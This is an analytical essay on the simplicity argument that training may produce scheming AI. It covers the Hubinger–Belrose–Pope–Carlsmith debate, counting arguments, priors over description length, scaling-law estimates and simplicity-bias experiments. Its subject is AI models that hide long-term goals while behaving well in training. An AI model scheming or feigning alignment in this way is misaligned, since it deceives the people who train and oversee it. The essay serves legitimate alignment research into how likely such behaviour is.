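Researchers argued over this reasoning in 2024 in the comments on AI Optimists' essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. The essay attacks the counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will memorize their training examples and fail on everything else.

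Their example was a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost every function that is right on the 992 problems is wrong on most of the others, so counting functions suggests that the network should have failed on new problems, but in practice networks do generalize.

Hubinger answered that the essay had counted the wrong things. He compared a program that needs n bits and then stops with one that needs 2n bits of core logic plus m bits that settle what it does on unseen inputs. On a tape of 2n + m bits, the shorter program leaves n + m bits free, so 2^(n+m) tapes contain it. The longer program fills the tape and comes in 2^m versions, so 2^m tapes contain one of them. The shorter program is therefore on 2^n times as many tapes, even though it seems to come in only one version. In another comment, he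 noted that adding code comments to a simple program doesn't change what it does, and that every such version counts.

By this reasoning, the addition network should generalize. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14 bits each, or about 14,000 bits in total, while a general rule for addition is far shorter. A network could also learn the rule and then switch to something else on unseen problems. Belrose and Pope had suggested that this might be simple, since the network could give the same answer to every new problem. Carlsmith objected in the comments that fitting the training data with one function and then switching to a very different one doesn't seem simple at all. The tape for such a network must hold the addition rule, a second rule and a way to tell when to switch.

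Hubinger concluded that the success of deep learning makes scheming more likely. If networks prefer compact solutions that explain a lot of data, and scheming is such a solution, then the tendency that produces good generalization could also produce schemers. He said he would be much less worried if networks tended to memorize. The inference depends on scheming being compact, and the addition example gives no evidence of that.

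Belrose replied that Hubinger's phrase "indifference over infinite bitstrings" was misleading. No probability distribution can give the same positive probability to each of infinitely many strings, and the one Hubinger described gives exponentially more probability to shorter programs. Belrose called this a substantive assumption about what is more likely. Hubinger answered that the indifference is between 0 and 1 each time the computer reads a new bit, and that the exponential weighting follows from it.

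Fair coin flips treat every bit alike, but because a program stops reading at its own end, its probability halves with each extra bit of length. The derivation assumes that a random tape determines the program. It provides no evidence that SGD works this way, and Belrose saw no reason to expect the reasoning to carry over to neural networks.

The nearest counterpart in a network is the set of parameter settings that produce the same behavior. The fewer parameters an algorithm fixes, the more can vary freely, and the more settings implement it. Hubinger agreed with a commenter that one should count parameter settings rather than functions, and said his arguments had always been about parameter settings. He also admitted that researchers don't understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to count them effectively.

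### One schemer or all of them

The odds in the table compare one schemer with one rival, but the probability of schemers as a class is the sum over all their goals. If a class has M goals of L bits each, the sum is M × 2^-L = 2^-(L - log2 M), which is the probability of a single goal of L - log2 M bits.

If there are 2^50 concepts with addresses of equal length, every pointer takes 50 bits and the simplest schemer goal saves no bits. But if half of those concepts would motivate scheming, there are 2^49 schemer goals, and together they are as probable as a single goal that takes one bit to specify. Schemers as a class then have odds of 2^49 to one against a single rival goal, or about 560 trillion to one.

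A fairer comparison also counts the goals that would serve a well-behaved model. If there are 1,000 of these and a tenth of all concepts motivate scheming, the odds are about 2^37 to one in favor of scheming. The same numbers gave a saving of 37 bits when the concepts were listed in random order and only the simplest goal of each class counted. Schemers therefore keep their advantage when all addresses have equal length. The advantage comes from the number of goals that motivate scheming, and the choice of code determines whether the simplest of them is also shorter to specify.

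In his comments on the AI Optimists essay, Hubinger used this effect to argue that schemers could win even if the simplest aligned goal were simpler than the simplest schemer goal. Let a be the length of the simplest aligned goal. A schemer goal takes l bits to make it a long-term goal of some kind and b bits to settle which one. Hubinger assumed that l < a < l + b. Since any long-term goal will do, the b bits don't lower the probability of schemers as a class, which is proportional to 2^-l.

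For example, if a is 30, l is 20 and b is 25, any particular schemer goal takes 45 bits and is about 33,000 times less probable than the aligned goal. But there are 2^25 such goals, and together they are about a thousand times as probable as the aligned one. Hubinger made the assumption only for the sake of argument, and he thinks the simplest schemer goal is probably simpler than the simplest aligned goal.

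Another commenter illustrated the idea by noting that a list such as "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "The goal is", the computer reads whatever random bits come next in memory as the goal. At 5 bits per letter, leaving out "helpfulness" saves 55 bits. This assumes that random bits would always make a goal that motivates scheming. If only one random string in a thousand did, the advantage would fall to about 45 bits, and if almost none did, it would disappear.

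Hubinger's formula also assumes that only one goal without a long-term aim is good enough to survive training. A commenter pointed out that there could be many, since a model might aim at any of several things that correlate closely with reward, and Hubinger accepted this. In the numerical example, about a thousand non-schemer goals of 30 bits each would cancel the schemers' advantage. The comparison therefore depends on the number of non-schemer goals as well as the number of schemer goals.

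One commenter on the 2024 essay thought Hubinger was probably wrong to use the simplest goal to represent its whole class. Another replied that this shortcut matched a well-known approximation in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description length, but might be too imprecise for real networks.

The approximation works well in a general programming language because some concepts always have short descriptions, such as "the first concept in memory". If half of all concepts motivate scheming, one of the first few will do so and have a short description. A code with equal-length addresses has no such shortcuts, so its simplest goal is a poor guide to the class.

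Carlsmith's database lies between these two cases. A pointer to location n takes about log2(n) bits plus a constant, so the goal at location n has a probability proportional to 1/n. Suppose that every hundredth concept motivates scheming, starting at location 100 and continuing to location 2^50. Adding up 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on gives about 0.31, which is about 31 times the first term. Schemers as a class have odds of about 3,900 to 1 against the specified goal at location 12,634, compared with 126 to 1 for the simplest schemer. Looking only at the simplest goal understates the advantage by about 5 bits, a modest error compared with the uncertainty about the code.

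Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of any goal in it. In his analogy, it takes less work to get the gas molecules in a box spread roughly evenly than to get them all into a corner, because far more arrangements count as evenly spread. Similarly, some people who call schemer goals simple may mean only that SGD needs little work to reach one of them. Carlsmith regards this as largely a restatement of the counting argument, which he treats separately.

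Carlsmith defended a loose version of the counting argument in the comments on the 2024 essay. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out there on Saturday. Carlsmith would put a high probability on a Chinese restaurant, without claiming that Bob chose at random. Anyone who already believes scheming is likely for this kind of reason risks counting the size of the class twice if they also cite simplicity, because only the part of the simplicity advantage that comes from shorter descriptions is new.

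### Whether SGD selects in proportion to simplicity

The odds in the table follow from the exponential prior, which Carlsmith doesn't take for granted. In a footnote, he reads Hubinger as imagining that SGD selects a model with probability proportionate to its simplicity, which would justify judging a class of models either by its simplest member or by the number of its members. Without that assumption, a saving of 50 bits may not give odds of 10^15 to 1, and it could be as unimportant as Carlsmith suspects.

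Belrose and Hubinger disagreed over the same point. Belrose did not dispute the algebra, and allowed that Hubinger might be right that scheming could result under the Solomonoff prior, which is the exponential prior over all programs for a universal computer. But Belrose took this as a reason to reject the prior as a model of machine learning, arguing that deep learning does not meaningfully resemble it. Hubinger replied that he had used the prior to show what was wrong with the essay's way of counting, and that it was not his real reason for expecting scheming.

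Taken literally, "in proportion to simplicity" could also describe a prior under which the share of the model saved matters. Suppose a model's probability were proportional to 1/K, where K is its total description length. Saving 50 bits in a trillion-bit model would then make a schemer only about 1.00000000005 times as probable as its rival. The excess over 1 is one in 20 billion, the share that Carlsmith calculated. The rest of the model cancels only under an exponential prior, where the probability falls by a fixed factor with each extra bit.

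But a prior of 1/K would put nearly all the probability on the longest programs the network could hold, because the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each extra bit while the probability of each would hardly fall. These would mostly be the memorizing kind that Belrose and Pope rightly say training does not produce. Something must penalize complicated programs steeply enough to offset their number. That is a reason to take an exponential penalty seriously for whole programs, but it doesn't settle how much a few extra bits in the goal would lower a model's probability.

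Carlsmith mentions another reason for comparing the simplest models, which is that SGD might just select the simplest model that does well. Model size would be irrelevant under that rule too, because a saving of one bit would decide the outcome whether the model had a billion parameters or a trillion.

The objection to measuring the saving as a share follows from the exponential argument in Hubinger's talk. None of the comments under the talk discusses Carlsmith's estimates, which appeared more than a year after it.

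Under an exponential prior, the saving can matter even if each extra bit lowers a model's probability by less than half. A 50-bit saving gives odds of at least 2 to 1 if each extra bit lowers the probability by about 1.4% or more. For the 7-bit saving in the database example, the threshold is about 9%.

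## When the size of the model does matter

If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the size of the whole model cancels out of the comparison. Size does matter if training favors simplicity only because a simpler goal leaves more of the network free to earn reward, since a few spare parameters are worth less in a large network than in a small one. It also matters if the network is so large that short goals appear in it regardless of their exact length.

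### Two reasons training might favor simpler goals

In Carlsmith's contributors-to-reward frame, training selects only for high reward. A schemer with a simpler goal stores that goal in fewer parameters, the network uses the spare ones for something else, and the schemer scores a little higher than a training saint. In his extra-criteria frame, the two models score the same, but training also favors simplicity for its own sake and so selects the schemer. The exponential prior is an extra-criteria view, since it favors short descriptions before any reward is counted.

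Carlsmith gives epoch-wise double descent as a case where criteria beyond training error may affect which solution SGD finds. A network reaches zero error on its training examples but still does badly on new ones. With further training, its error on new examples falls again. The training error was already zero, so one explanation is that the longer run gives SGD's inductive bias more time to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well.

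Even so, Carlsmith finds the story about spare parameters the most compelling reason to think simplicity matters, because training certainly selects for reward. Hubinger told him that, with the right constants, asking which model scores best under a fixed bias is equivalent to asking which model the bias favors at a fixed score. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice between the two questions irrelevant. He compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood criteria. To predict which house this person buys, he would look mainly at the price.

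### What fifty spare parameters earn

Scaling laws give a rough idea of how much extra parameters help. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of its training text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In pretraining, low loss is the equivalent of high reward.

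In the simplest scaling law, the loss L falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

L = c × N^-a

Adding a small number of parameters dN then changes the loss by the fraction

dL / L = -a × dN / N

So under the contributors-to-reward frame, the share of the model that a schemer saves is the right thing to measure.

In their influential 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076. With that exponent, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Carlsmith's upper bound on the size of a pointer was 50 parameters in a trillion, a share of 5 × 10^-11. Freeing those 50 parameters would lower the loss by a fraction of about 4 × 10^-12.

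Newer fits add a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half as large as it is. They trained small language models and found an exponent of about 0.35 for the part of the loss above the floor. They also refitted the data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study and got

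L = 1.8172 + 477.82 × N^-0.3473 + 2143.62 × D^-0.3672

where D is the number of training tokens. For a trillion parameters, the middle term is about 0.032 nats, out of a total loss of about 1.9. Freeing 50 parameters then lowers the loss by

0.3473 × 0.0325 × 5 × 10^-11 ≈ 5.6 × 10^-13 nats per token

This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. The gain is smaller than Kaplan's exponent implies, even though the new exponent is larger, because the new exponent applies only to the small part of the loss that extra parameters can remove. By the same fit, adding about 425 tokens, roughly a page of text, to a training set of ten trillion tokens would give the same improvement.

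The calculation extrapolates the fit well beyond its data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly, but that extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors. Barkeshli and colleagues consider the Chinchilla formula a relatively poor fit. But even if the true gain were a hundred times larger than calculated, it would still be under 10^-10 nats per token.

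Fifty spare parameters may also be worth less than the formula implies. Scaling laws come from comparing networks whose sizes differ by far more than fifty parameters, and a network that already has unused capacity gains nothing from a little more. By average loss, then, Carlsmith is right that a simpler goal's advantage is negligible.

### Adding up the gain over the training data

A Bayesian learner weighs each candidate model by the probability the model gave to all the evidence. The probability of a training set is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the total loss. If one model's total loss is g nats lower than another's, the evidence favors it by a factor of e^g.

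Ten trillion tokens is a realistic amount of training text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that its developers pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. Over ten trillion tokens, a gain of 5.6 × 10^-13 nats per token adds up to 5.6 nats, which favors the schemer by about 280 to 1.

The same point follows from a standard formula in singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. The formula appears in work by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. For a region of parameter settings around one solution, they write the free energy as approximately

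F = n × L_n + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, L_n is the average loss, and λ measures the solution's complexity, which is lower when many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well. The Bayesian learner gives more probability to regions with lower free energy. The first term corresponds to the contributors-to-reward frame and the second to the extra-criteria frame, which makes Hubinger's duality concrete. One of the constants to get right is n, which multiplies the average loss.

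Multiplying by the number of tokens also undoes most of the division by the size of the model. If a schemer frees s parameters, its total gain is

total gain ≈ (D / N) × a × R × s

where R is the part of the loss that depends on size, about 0.032 nats in the example. The number of parameters now appears mainly in the ratio D / N, the number of training tokens per parameter, and developers tend to increase data and parameters together. If both grow tenfold, the share that 50 parameters represent falls by a factor of ten, but the total gain falls only by a little over half.

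For a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, each spare parameter is worth about 0.11 nats in total, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. So even if simplicity matters only through reward, the odds grow exponentially with the absolute saving for a learner that adds up its losses, though more slowly than under a prior that halves with each extra bit. The table compares the two at one parameter per bit.

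| Parameters saved | Gain per token (nats) | Total gain over 10^13 tokens (nats) | Odds from the total gain | Odds if each bit halves the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 × 10^-14 | 0.8 | about 2 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^-13 | 2.3 | about 10 to 1 | about a million to 1 |
| 50 | 6 × 10^-13 | 5.6 | about 280 to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |

The totals depend heavily on the scaling law and the training run. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a total gain of about 33 nats for 50 parameters. Arcee's own model is sparse and uses only 13 billion parameters on each token, so the formula may not describe it. For a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, Kaplan's exponent gives about 72 nats for the same 50 parameters, or about 2 bits each. That is a steeper penalty than the exponential prior, but Kaplan's law has no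 floor and fits the data worse.

Adding up the loss over all the training tokens can also work against schemers. An advantage of 50 bits under an exponential prior is about 35 nats. A schemer would lose that whole advantage over ten trillion tokens if it did worse than its rival by 3.5 × 10^-12 nats per token. Carlsmith makes a similar point with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the schemers' numerical advantage. Large training runs take many more steps than that. At Arcee's largest batch size, about 134 million tokens, training on 17 trillion tokens takes about 127,000 steps.

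### Whether training can detect such small differences

The size of the saving relative to the model is therefore decisive only if training cannot detect differences of a few nats, or tens of nats, spread over trillions of tokens. SGD probably can't detect them, because it estimates the slope of the loss from one batch of text at a time and moves a single network a little way down that slope. It never compares the total loss of a finished schemer with that of a finished saint.

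Two networks from separate training runs also differ in much more than their goals. Suppose the log-probabilities they give to a typical token differ by 0.01 nats, in a random direction. Over ten trillion tokens, these differences add up to a gap of about 0.01 × √(10^13), or roughly 30,000 nats, so 5.6 nats hardly affect which network has the lower total. An ideal Bayesian learner would not have this problem, because it would consider every world model with both goals and the random differences would cancel. But ordinary training produces only one network.

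The randomness in each batch also makes small differences matter less. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, in special cases, this noise acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) divided by the batch size. Noisy training spreads over solutions with similar losses, much as a warm physical system doesn't settle into its lowest-energy state. If the noise meant that training distinguished between solutions only as well as a Bayesian learner with ten billion tokens instead of ten trillion, the gain from 50 parameters would be about 0.006 nats, giving odds of about 1.006 to 1 in the schemer's favor.

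There is some evidence that SGD resembles a Bayesian learner after a correction of this kind. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared the solutions found by many identical small networks, trained on a toy classification problem, with an approximate Bayesian distribution. SGD favored a different cluster of solutions. Tempering the SGD distribution, which adjusts how sharply it concentrates on its most likely solutions, made the two distributions agree almost entirely. The problem was tiny, so the result doesn't indicate the right temperature for a large language model.

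Even a strong statistical preference may take a long time to have any effect. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalize. Cullen and colleagues attribute the eventual preference for the general solution to its lower complexity, and the timing of the switch to the dynamics of optimization. A preference worth a few nats could easily have no effect before training ends.

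Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He calls a training process slack if it does not push a model hard enough to exploit every small improvement. He generously estimates that storing a concept takes a millionth of the parameters, and he thinks even a saving that large would probably be lost in the noise from choices such as when developers stop training or how long a scratchpad (space for written reasoning) they give the model. The saving of 50 parameters is 20,000 times smaller.

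The case for ignoring the saving is stronger in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. This is also the stage where a goal such as "get reward on the episode" most obviously applies. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) observes that all the useful information in this training is in the reward. If the reward is pass or fail, each attempt provides at most one bit, however many tokens the model writes.

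Suppose a model fails 10% of its attempts, and 50 spare parameters reduce its failures by a fraction of 1.7 × 10^-11, the same fraction by which they reduce the size-dependent part of the pretraining loss. Over 100 million attempts, the expected number of extra successes is about 0.00017, which means there is about one chance in 6,000 that any attempt turns out differently. A learner can't use an advantage that almost certainly never appears in its data. So if the goal forms during reinforcement learning and simplicity matters only through reward, Carlsmith's use of the share is sound.

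### When short goals turn up anyway

The size of the network can also matter without any link to reward. If the network is a random string of N bits, N cancels out of the ratio between two pieces only while each piece is unlikely to appear. The chance of finding at least one copy of a k-bit piece is approximately

P = 1 - e^(-N × 2^-k)

and once N × 2^-k is well above 1, the piece is almost certain to be there. Making it shorter then gains nothing.

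Whole models are too long for this, but a goal of 15 or 30 bits is short enough, and a network that has already learned a world model and how to plan may contain many fragments that could serve as goals. The table gives the chance that a goal of a given length appears somewhere in the string. These figures are also illustrative, not published results.

| Length of string | 15-bit goal | 30-bit goal | 50-bit goal | Advantage of 15 bits over 30 | Advantage of 30 bits over 50 |
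|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 bits | almost certain | 61% | 1 in 1.1 million | 1.7 to 1 | about 680,000 to 1 |
| 10^12 bits | almost certain | almost certain | 1 in 1,100 | none | about 1,100 to 1 |
| 10^15 bits | almost certain | almost certain | 59% | none | 1.7 to 1 |
| Exponential prior, any length | | | | about 33,000 to 1 | about a million to 1 |

A shorter goal has no advantage when the goals being compared are all under about log2(N) bits, which is 40 bits when N is a trillion. If each of a trillion parameters holds 16 bits, the threshold rises only to 44. In Carlsmith's database example, the longest pointer to any of the competing goals is the one to reward on the episode, at about 15 bits. A random string of either size would contain all of those goals, so the schemer's saving of 7 or 8.5 bits would not make its goal any more likely to appear. With N at a trillion, a rival goal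 of 50 bits would still be about 1,100 times less likely to appear than a 15-bit goal, compared with about 34 billion times under the exponential prior.

The analogy has serious limits because a network can contain a goal without pursuing it. A language model that can write a convincing miser has some representation of wanting money, but that representation does not determine how the model answers a question about cooking. A goal controls the output only if the rest of the network connects it to planning and action.

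Whether shorter goals keep their advantage depends on how that connection forms. Suppose control goes to a random place in the string. The chance of finding a particular goal there is 2^-15 if it is 15 bits long and 2^-30 if it is 30 bits long, so the shorter goal is again about 33,000 times as likely to gain control, whatever the size of the string. It has more copies, and each copy is another chance. The advantage disappears only if one copy is enough, for example because training finds whichever goals are present and strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. Even then, schemers could benefit from the number of different goals that motivate scheming, since more of the fragments available to training would be schemer goals.

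A trained network is also not a random string, because training shapes the parameters that hold the world model. The goals that appear there are probably ones that came up often in the training data, regardless of their length in some general code. A goal may also be spread over many parameters that also do other work, in which case no particular stretch of the network contains it and there is nothing to count.

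## How strongly real training penalizes extra bits

If training favors simplicity only because spare parameters earn reward, saving tens of bits has almost no effect. It can matter only if training also penalizes description length directly. If each extra bit multiplies a model's probability by 2^-a, where a is the slope of the penalty, a saving of s bits gives odds of 2^(a × s) to 1 in favor of the simpler model. The exponential prior has a slope of 1.

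A slope far below 1 can still matter. A 50-bit saving gives odds of 10 to 1 at a slope of only about 0.07, and a 7-bit saving does so at about 0.47. Experiments found slopes above 0.07 in every system below that has a figure, but they measured the penalty on whole functions, not on goals.

### The simplicity-bias bound

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied systems that turn an input into an output, such as the chemistry that folds an RNA sequence into a structure. They asked how probable each output is if the inputs are random. Later researchers applied their answer to neural networks, where the input is a random setting of the parameters and the output is the function f that the network computes. The answer is an approximate form of the Levin bound with an adjustable slope:

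P(f) ≤ 2^(-a × K(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of f's description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on f. No general method can compute the true Kolmogorov complexity, so Dingle and colleagues mostly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that counts the distinct patterns in a string.

For RNA, they simulated the folding of 20,000 random sequences of 55 letters. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible structures account for half of all sequences, and the most probable structures are simple. The slope was 0.32 for RNA, 0.31 for a model of the body's daily clock, 0.60 for a model of financial trading and 0.13 for a set of rules that generate plant shapes. The table shows how much the slope changes the odds for a given number of bits saved, if the odds follow the bound.

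| Slope | Where it comes from | 7 bits saved | 20 bits saved | 50 bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | assumed, for comparison | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.13 | plant shapes | 1.9 to 1 | 6 to 1 | about 90 to 1 |
| 0.32 | RNA structures | 4.7 to 1 | 84 to 1 | about 66,000 to 1 |
| 0.60 | trading model | 18 to 1 | about 4,100 to 1 | about a billion to 1 |
| 1 | exponential prior | 128 to 1 | about a million to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |

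Part of the variation comes from the measure of complexity. Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope as

a ≈ log2(number of possible outputs) / (complexity of the most complex output)

RNA sequences of this length have about 10^13 possible structures, so identifying one takes about 43 bits. A slope of 0.32 implies that the Lempel-Ziv measure assigns about 135 bits to the most complex structure. Each extra measured bit therefore lowers a structure's probability by only about 20%, rather than halving it.

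The same correction applies to pointers. If a model has 2^50 concepts and the longest pointer takes 50 bits, the formula gives a slope of 1. Under the Elias gamma code, the longest pointer takes about 100 bits, so the slope is about 0.5. In Carlsmith's database example, that code doubles the schemer's saving from 7 bits to 14, but with half the slope the odds stay at 128 to 1. The odds can therefore be less sensitive to the choice of code than the number of bits is, and a saving in bits means little without the corresponding slope.

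### Random networks and trained networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured neural networks' bias toward simple functions, using functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). Their network had 10 layers and could represent all of them. They set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

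With weights drawn from a narrow distribution, the probability of a function was close to 2^-K, a slope of about 1. Making the distribution eight times as wide weakened the bias, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. A slope of 1 would have made them about 10^36 times as probable, so the slope in the wider case was roughly 0.7.

Even this modest change seriously damaged learning. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, while the probability of each falls as 2^(-aK), where a is the slope, so their total probability is proportional to 2^((1-a)K). With a slope of 1, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a slope of 0.7, the total probability of functions at a given complexity is about 33,000 times that of functions 50 bits simpler.

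Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, with 1,000 random starting points for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse than the other on simple targets, and both did badly on complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

They also checked that training by SGD preserves the bias. They multiplied the probability that a random network has a given complexity by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the training data, then compared the result with the distribution SGD produced. The two were very similar. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, found that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner across several standard networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depend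 on the optimizer.

The pattern also appeared in image recognition. Networks with more widely spread initial weights or more layers were more likely to compute complex functions when their weights were random, and they generalized worse on handwritten digits and small photographs. These networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the full calculation.

These experiments are the best evidence for an exchange rate of about one halving per bit. If the slope were 0.1, complex functions would far outweigh simple ones, and networks would not generalize as well as they do. But 100 million samples will usually miss a function less probable than one in 100 million, which is about 27 halvings. The samples therefore test the slope only for more probable functions, and applying it to less probable ones is extrapolation.

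It is also unclear whether the same slope applies to goals. Carlsmith notes in *Simplicity arguments* that SGD may favor simple functions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, so the preference helps it fit data. This explanation does not extend easily to goals, because there is no "true goal" that a simpler goal would fit better. But if the penalty exists because longer algorithms take up less of the parameter space, it should apply to every part of a network, including whatever specifies its goal.

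### Where gradient training goes its own way

Newer experiments show that gradient training strongly favors some solutions for reasons other than the share of parameter space they occupy. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied small image classifiers whose weights were each +1 or -1. It used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit the training images perfectly and how well those settings classified new images.

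In a basic network, a typical parameter setting that perfectly fit 30 training images of handwritten digits classified 28.5% of new images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but with 600 images it was still 5 to 14 percentage points across the networks and two datasets tested. The number of perfect fits falls rapidly on either side of the typical accuracy, so gradient descent reliably finds networks that random sampling would almost never find.

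A preference that strong could easily outweigh a 50-bit difference between two goals, or add to it. Pakman and colleagues caution that their binary networks are not a model of large-scale training, and the trend in their results suggests that the optimizer's own bias matters less with more data. But that bias would have to become extremely small before a 7-bit difference reliably decided the outcome.

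Gradient descent can also fail to find a function with a short description. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s among certain chosen input bits is odd. Specifying which 10 of 100 input bits to count takes about 44 bits, so its description is short. But *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares two kinds of network on such tasks, cites a proof that training networks with one hidden layer on fixed parities fails, and the failure gets exponentially worse as the number of chosen bits grows. The same paper describes other work from 2026 in which transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had a simplicity bias so extreme that they failed to learn from certain noisy datasets. The strength of the bias therefore varies with the architecture, and a short goal may still be hard to reach.

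### Why the bound can't settle a difference of fifty bits

Suppose the slope is 1 and a schemer's algorithm is 50 bits shorter than its rival's. The ceiling on the schemer's probability is then 2^50 times as high as the rival's, because the constant b is the same for both and cancels. But either algorithm's probability can be below its ceiling. If the schemer's actual probability is 2^60 times below its ceiling and the rival's is at its ceiling, the rival is about a thousand times as probable.

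Dingle and colleagues explain that an output produced by a random input is usually fairly close to the upper bound on its probability, but many outputs that random inputs rarely produce, including simple ones, are far below it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of this kind of bias. In the model of the daily clock, most of the sampled outputs were within one or two factors of ten of the bound, or about 3 to 7 bits. That scatter can be as large as the 7-bit saving in Carlsmith's database. A 50-bit saving would exceed this scatter, but only if both goals are among the typical outputs.

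A lower bound would help, and one exists for programs on a universal computer. Levin's coding theorem puts the probability of an output of complexity K between 2^-K and 2^(-K+c), where c is an unknown constant. If the schemer's goal saves 50 bits, the odds in its favor are between 2^(50-c) and 2^(50+c) to 1. If c were 100, the odds could be anywhere from 10^15 to 1 against the schemer to about 10^45 to 1 in its favor. Dingle and colleagues note that such constants are provably negligible only in the limit of very large complexity.

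An unknown constant of 1,000 bits is a billionth of a trillion-bit description, small enough to ignore in a theorem about the limit. But a saving of 50 bits is a twentieth of that constant. Such theorems concern shares of the total description, so they cannot support a conclusion that depends on an absolute difference in bits.

A recent theorem about weight decay has the same limitation. Weight decay is a standard part of training that keeps pulling parameters toward zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the smallest total weight with which a looped network can compute a function is approximately proportional to

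K / log2(K)

where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run any program, and Musat assumes that it stores its weights at a fixed precision. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight carries information as well as its value.

For K of a trillion bits, each nonzero weight of the smallest size accounts for about 40 bits, so a 50-bit pointer would take one or two such weights. The theorem holds only to leading order and only for the best possible network, so it does not cleanly link weight decay to an exponential penalty. Musat found that random weights do not reproduce the exponential prior in these networks. As the networks grow, independently drawn weights produce either almost no networks of small norm, or almost only networks that never produce output. It remains open whether some distribution of the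 first kind still gives a reasonable prior over programs.

### Whether "simple" only means "probable"

Belrose and Pope raised a more basic objection in their essay for AI Optimists. A simple hypothesis can naturally be defined as one with a short description in an efficient language, but an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. They write that on this definition "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood", which is close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

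Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound is empty in the same way, and Dingle and colleagues' proof shows why. Given the system, a code that assigns short names to probable outputs takes only a fixed number of bits to state, so a bound of this kind holds for any system. Carlsmith compares this to the rule that shorter programs are more probable, which he thinks holds for any distribution over infinitely many programs.

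The bound is informative only if the system itself is also simple compared with its outputs. A description of an output is then about the same length whether or not it relies on the system, so researchers can measure complexity without knowing the probabilities. To show what happens when the system is not simple, Dingle and colleagues built one from a 32-by-32 table of random +1s and -1s. Some of its outputs were far more probable than others, but the probable ones were not especially simple.

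Carlsmith finds the experiments more interesting than the theorem. Lempel-Ziv complexity was designed for data compression, not fitted to neural networks, yet it predicts which functions random networks tend to compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) was the first of these experiments, and Mingard and colleagues say that other complexity measures give similar results. Because the prediction could have failed, this is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, at least for functions.

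The bound is much less informative about goals. A capable network already contains a world model when we ask which goal it has. Describing the network with its world model may take a trillion bits, while the goal takes perhaps 50, so the system is not simple compared with its outputs. Only the version of the bound that holds for any system still applies, and in that version a "short" pointer just means a probable one.

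Lempel-Ziv complexity is also the wrong measure here because it applies to outputs. A schemer and a training saint produce the same outputs during training, so their complexity on those inputs is equal. On other inputs, a schemer's behavior could look complicated even though its goal is short, because it chooses its actions through a long chain of planning. Dingle and colleagues exclude systems that often behave this way. Their example is the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which compress no better than random digits. A schemer with a tiny goal and a lot of reasoning is similar, so the experiments provide no direct evidence that networks favor it.

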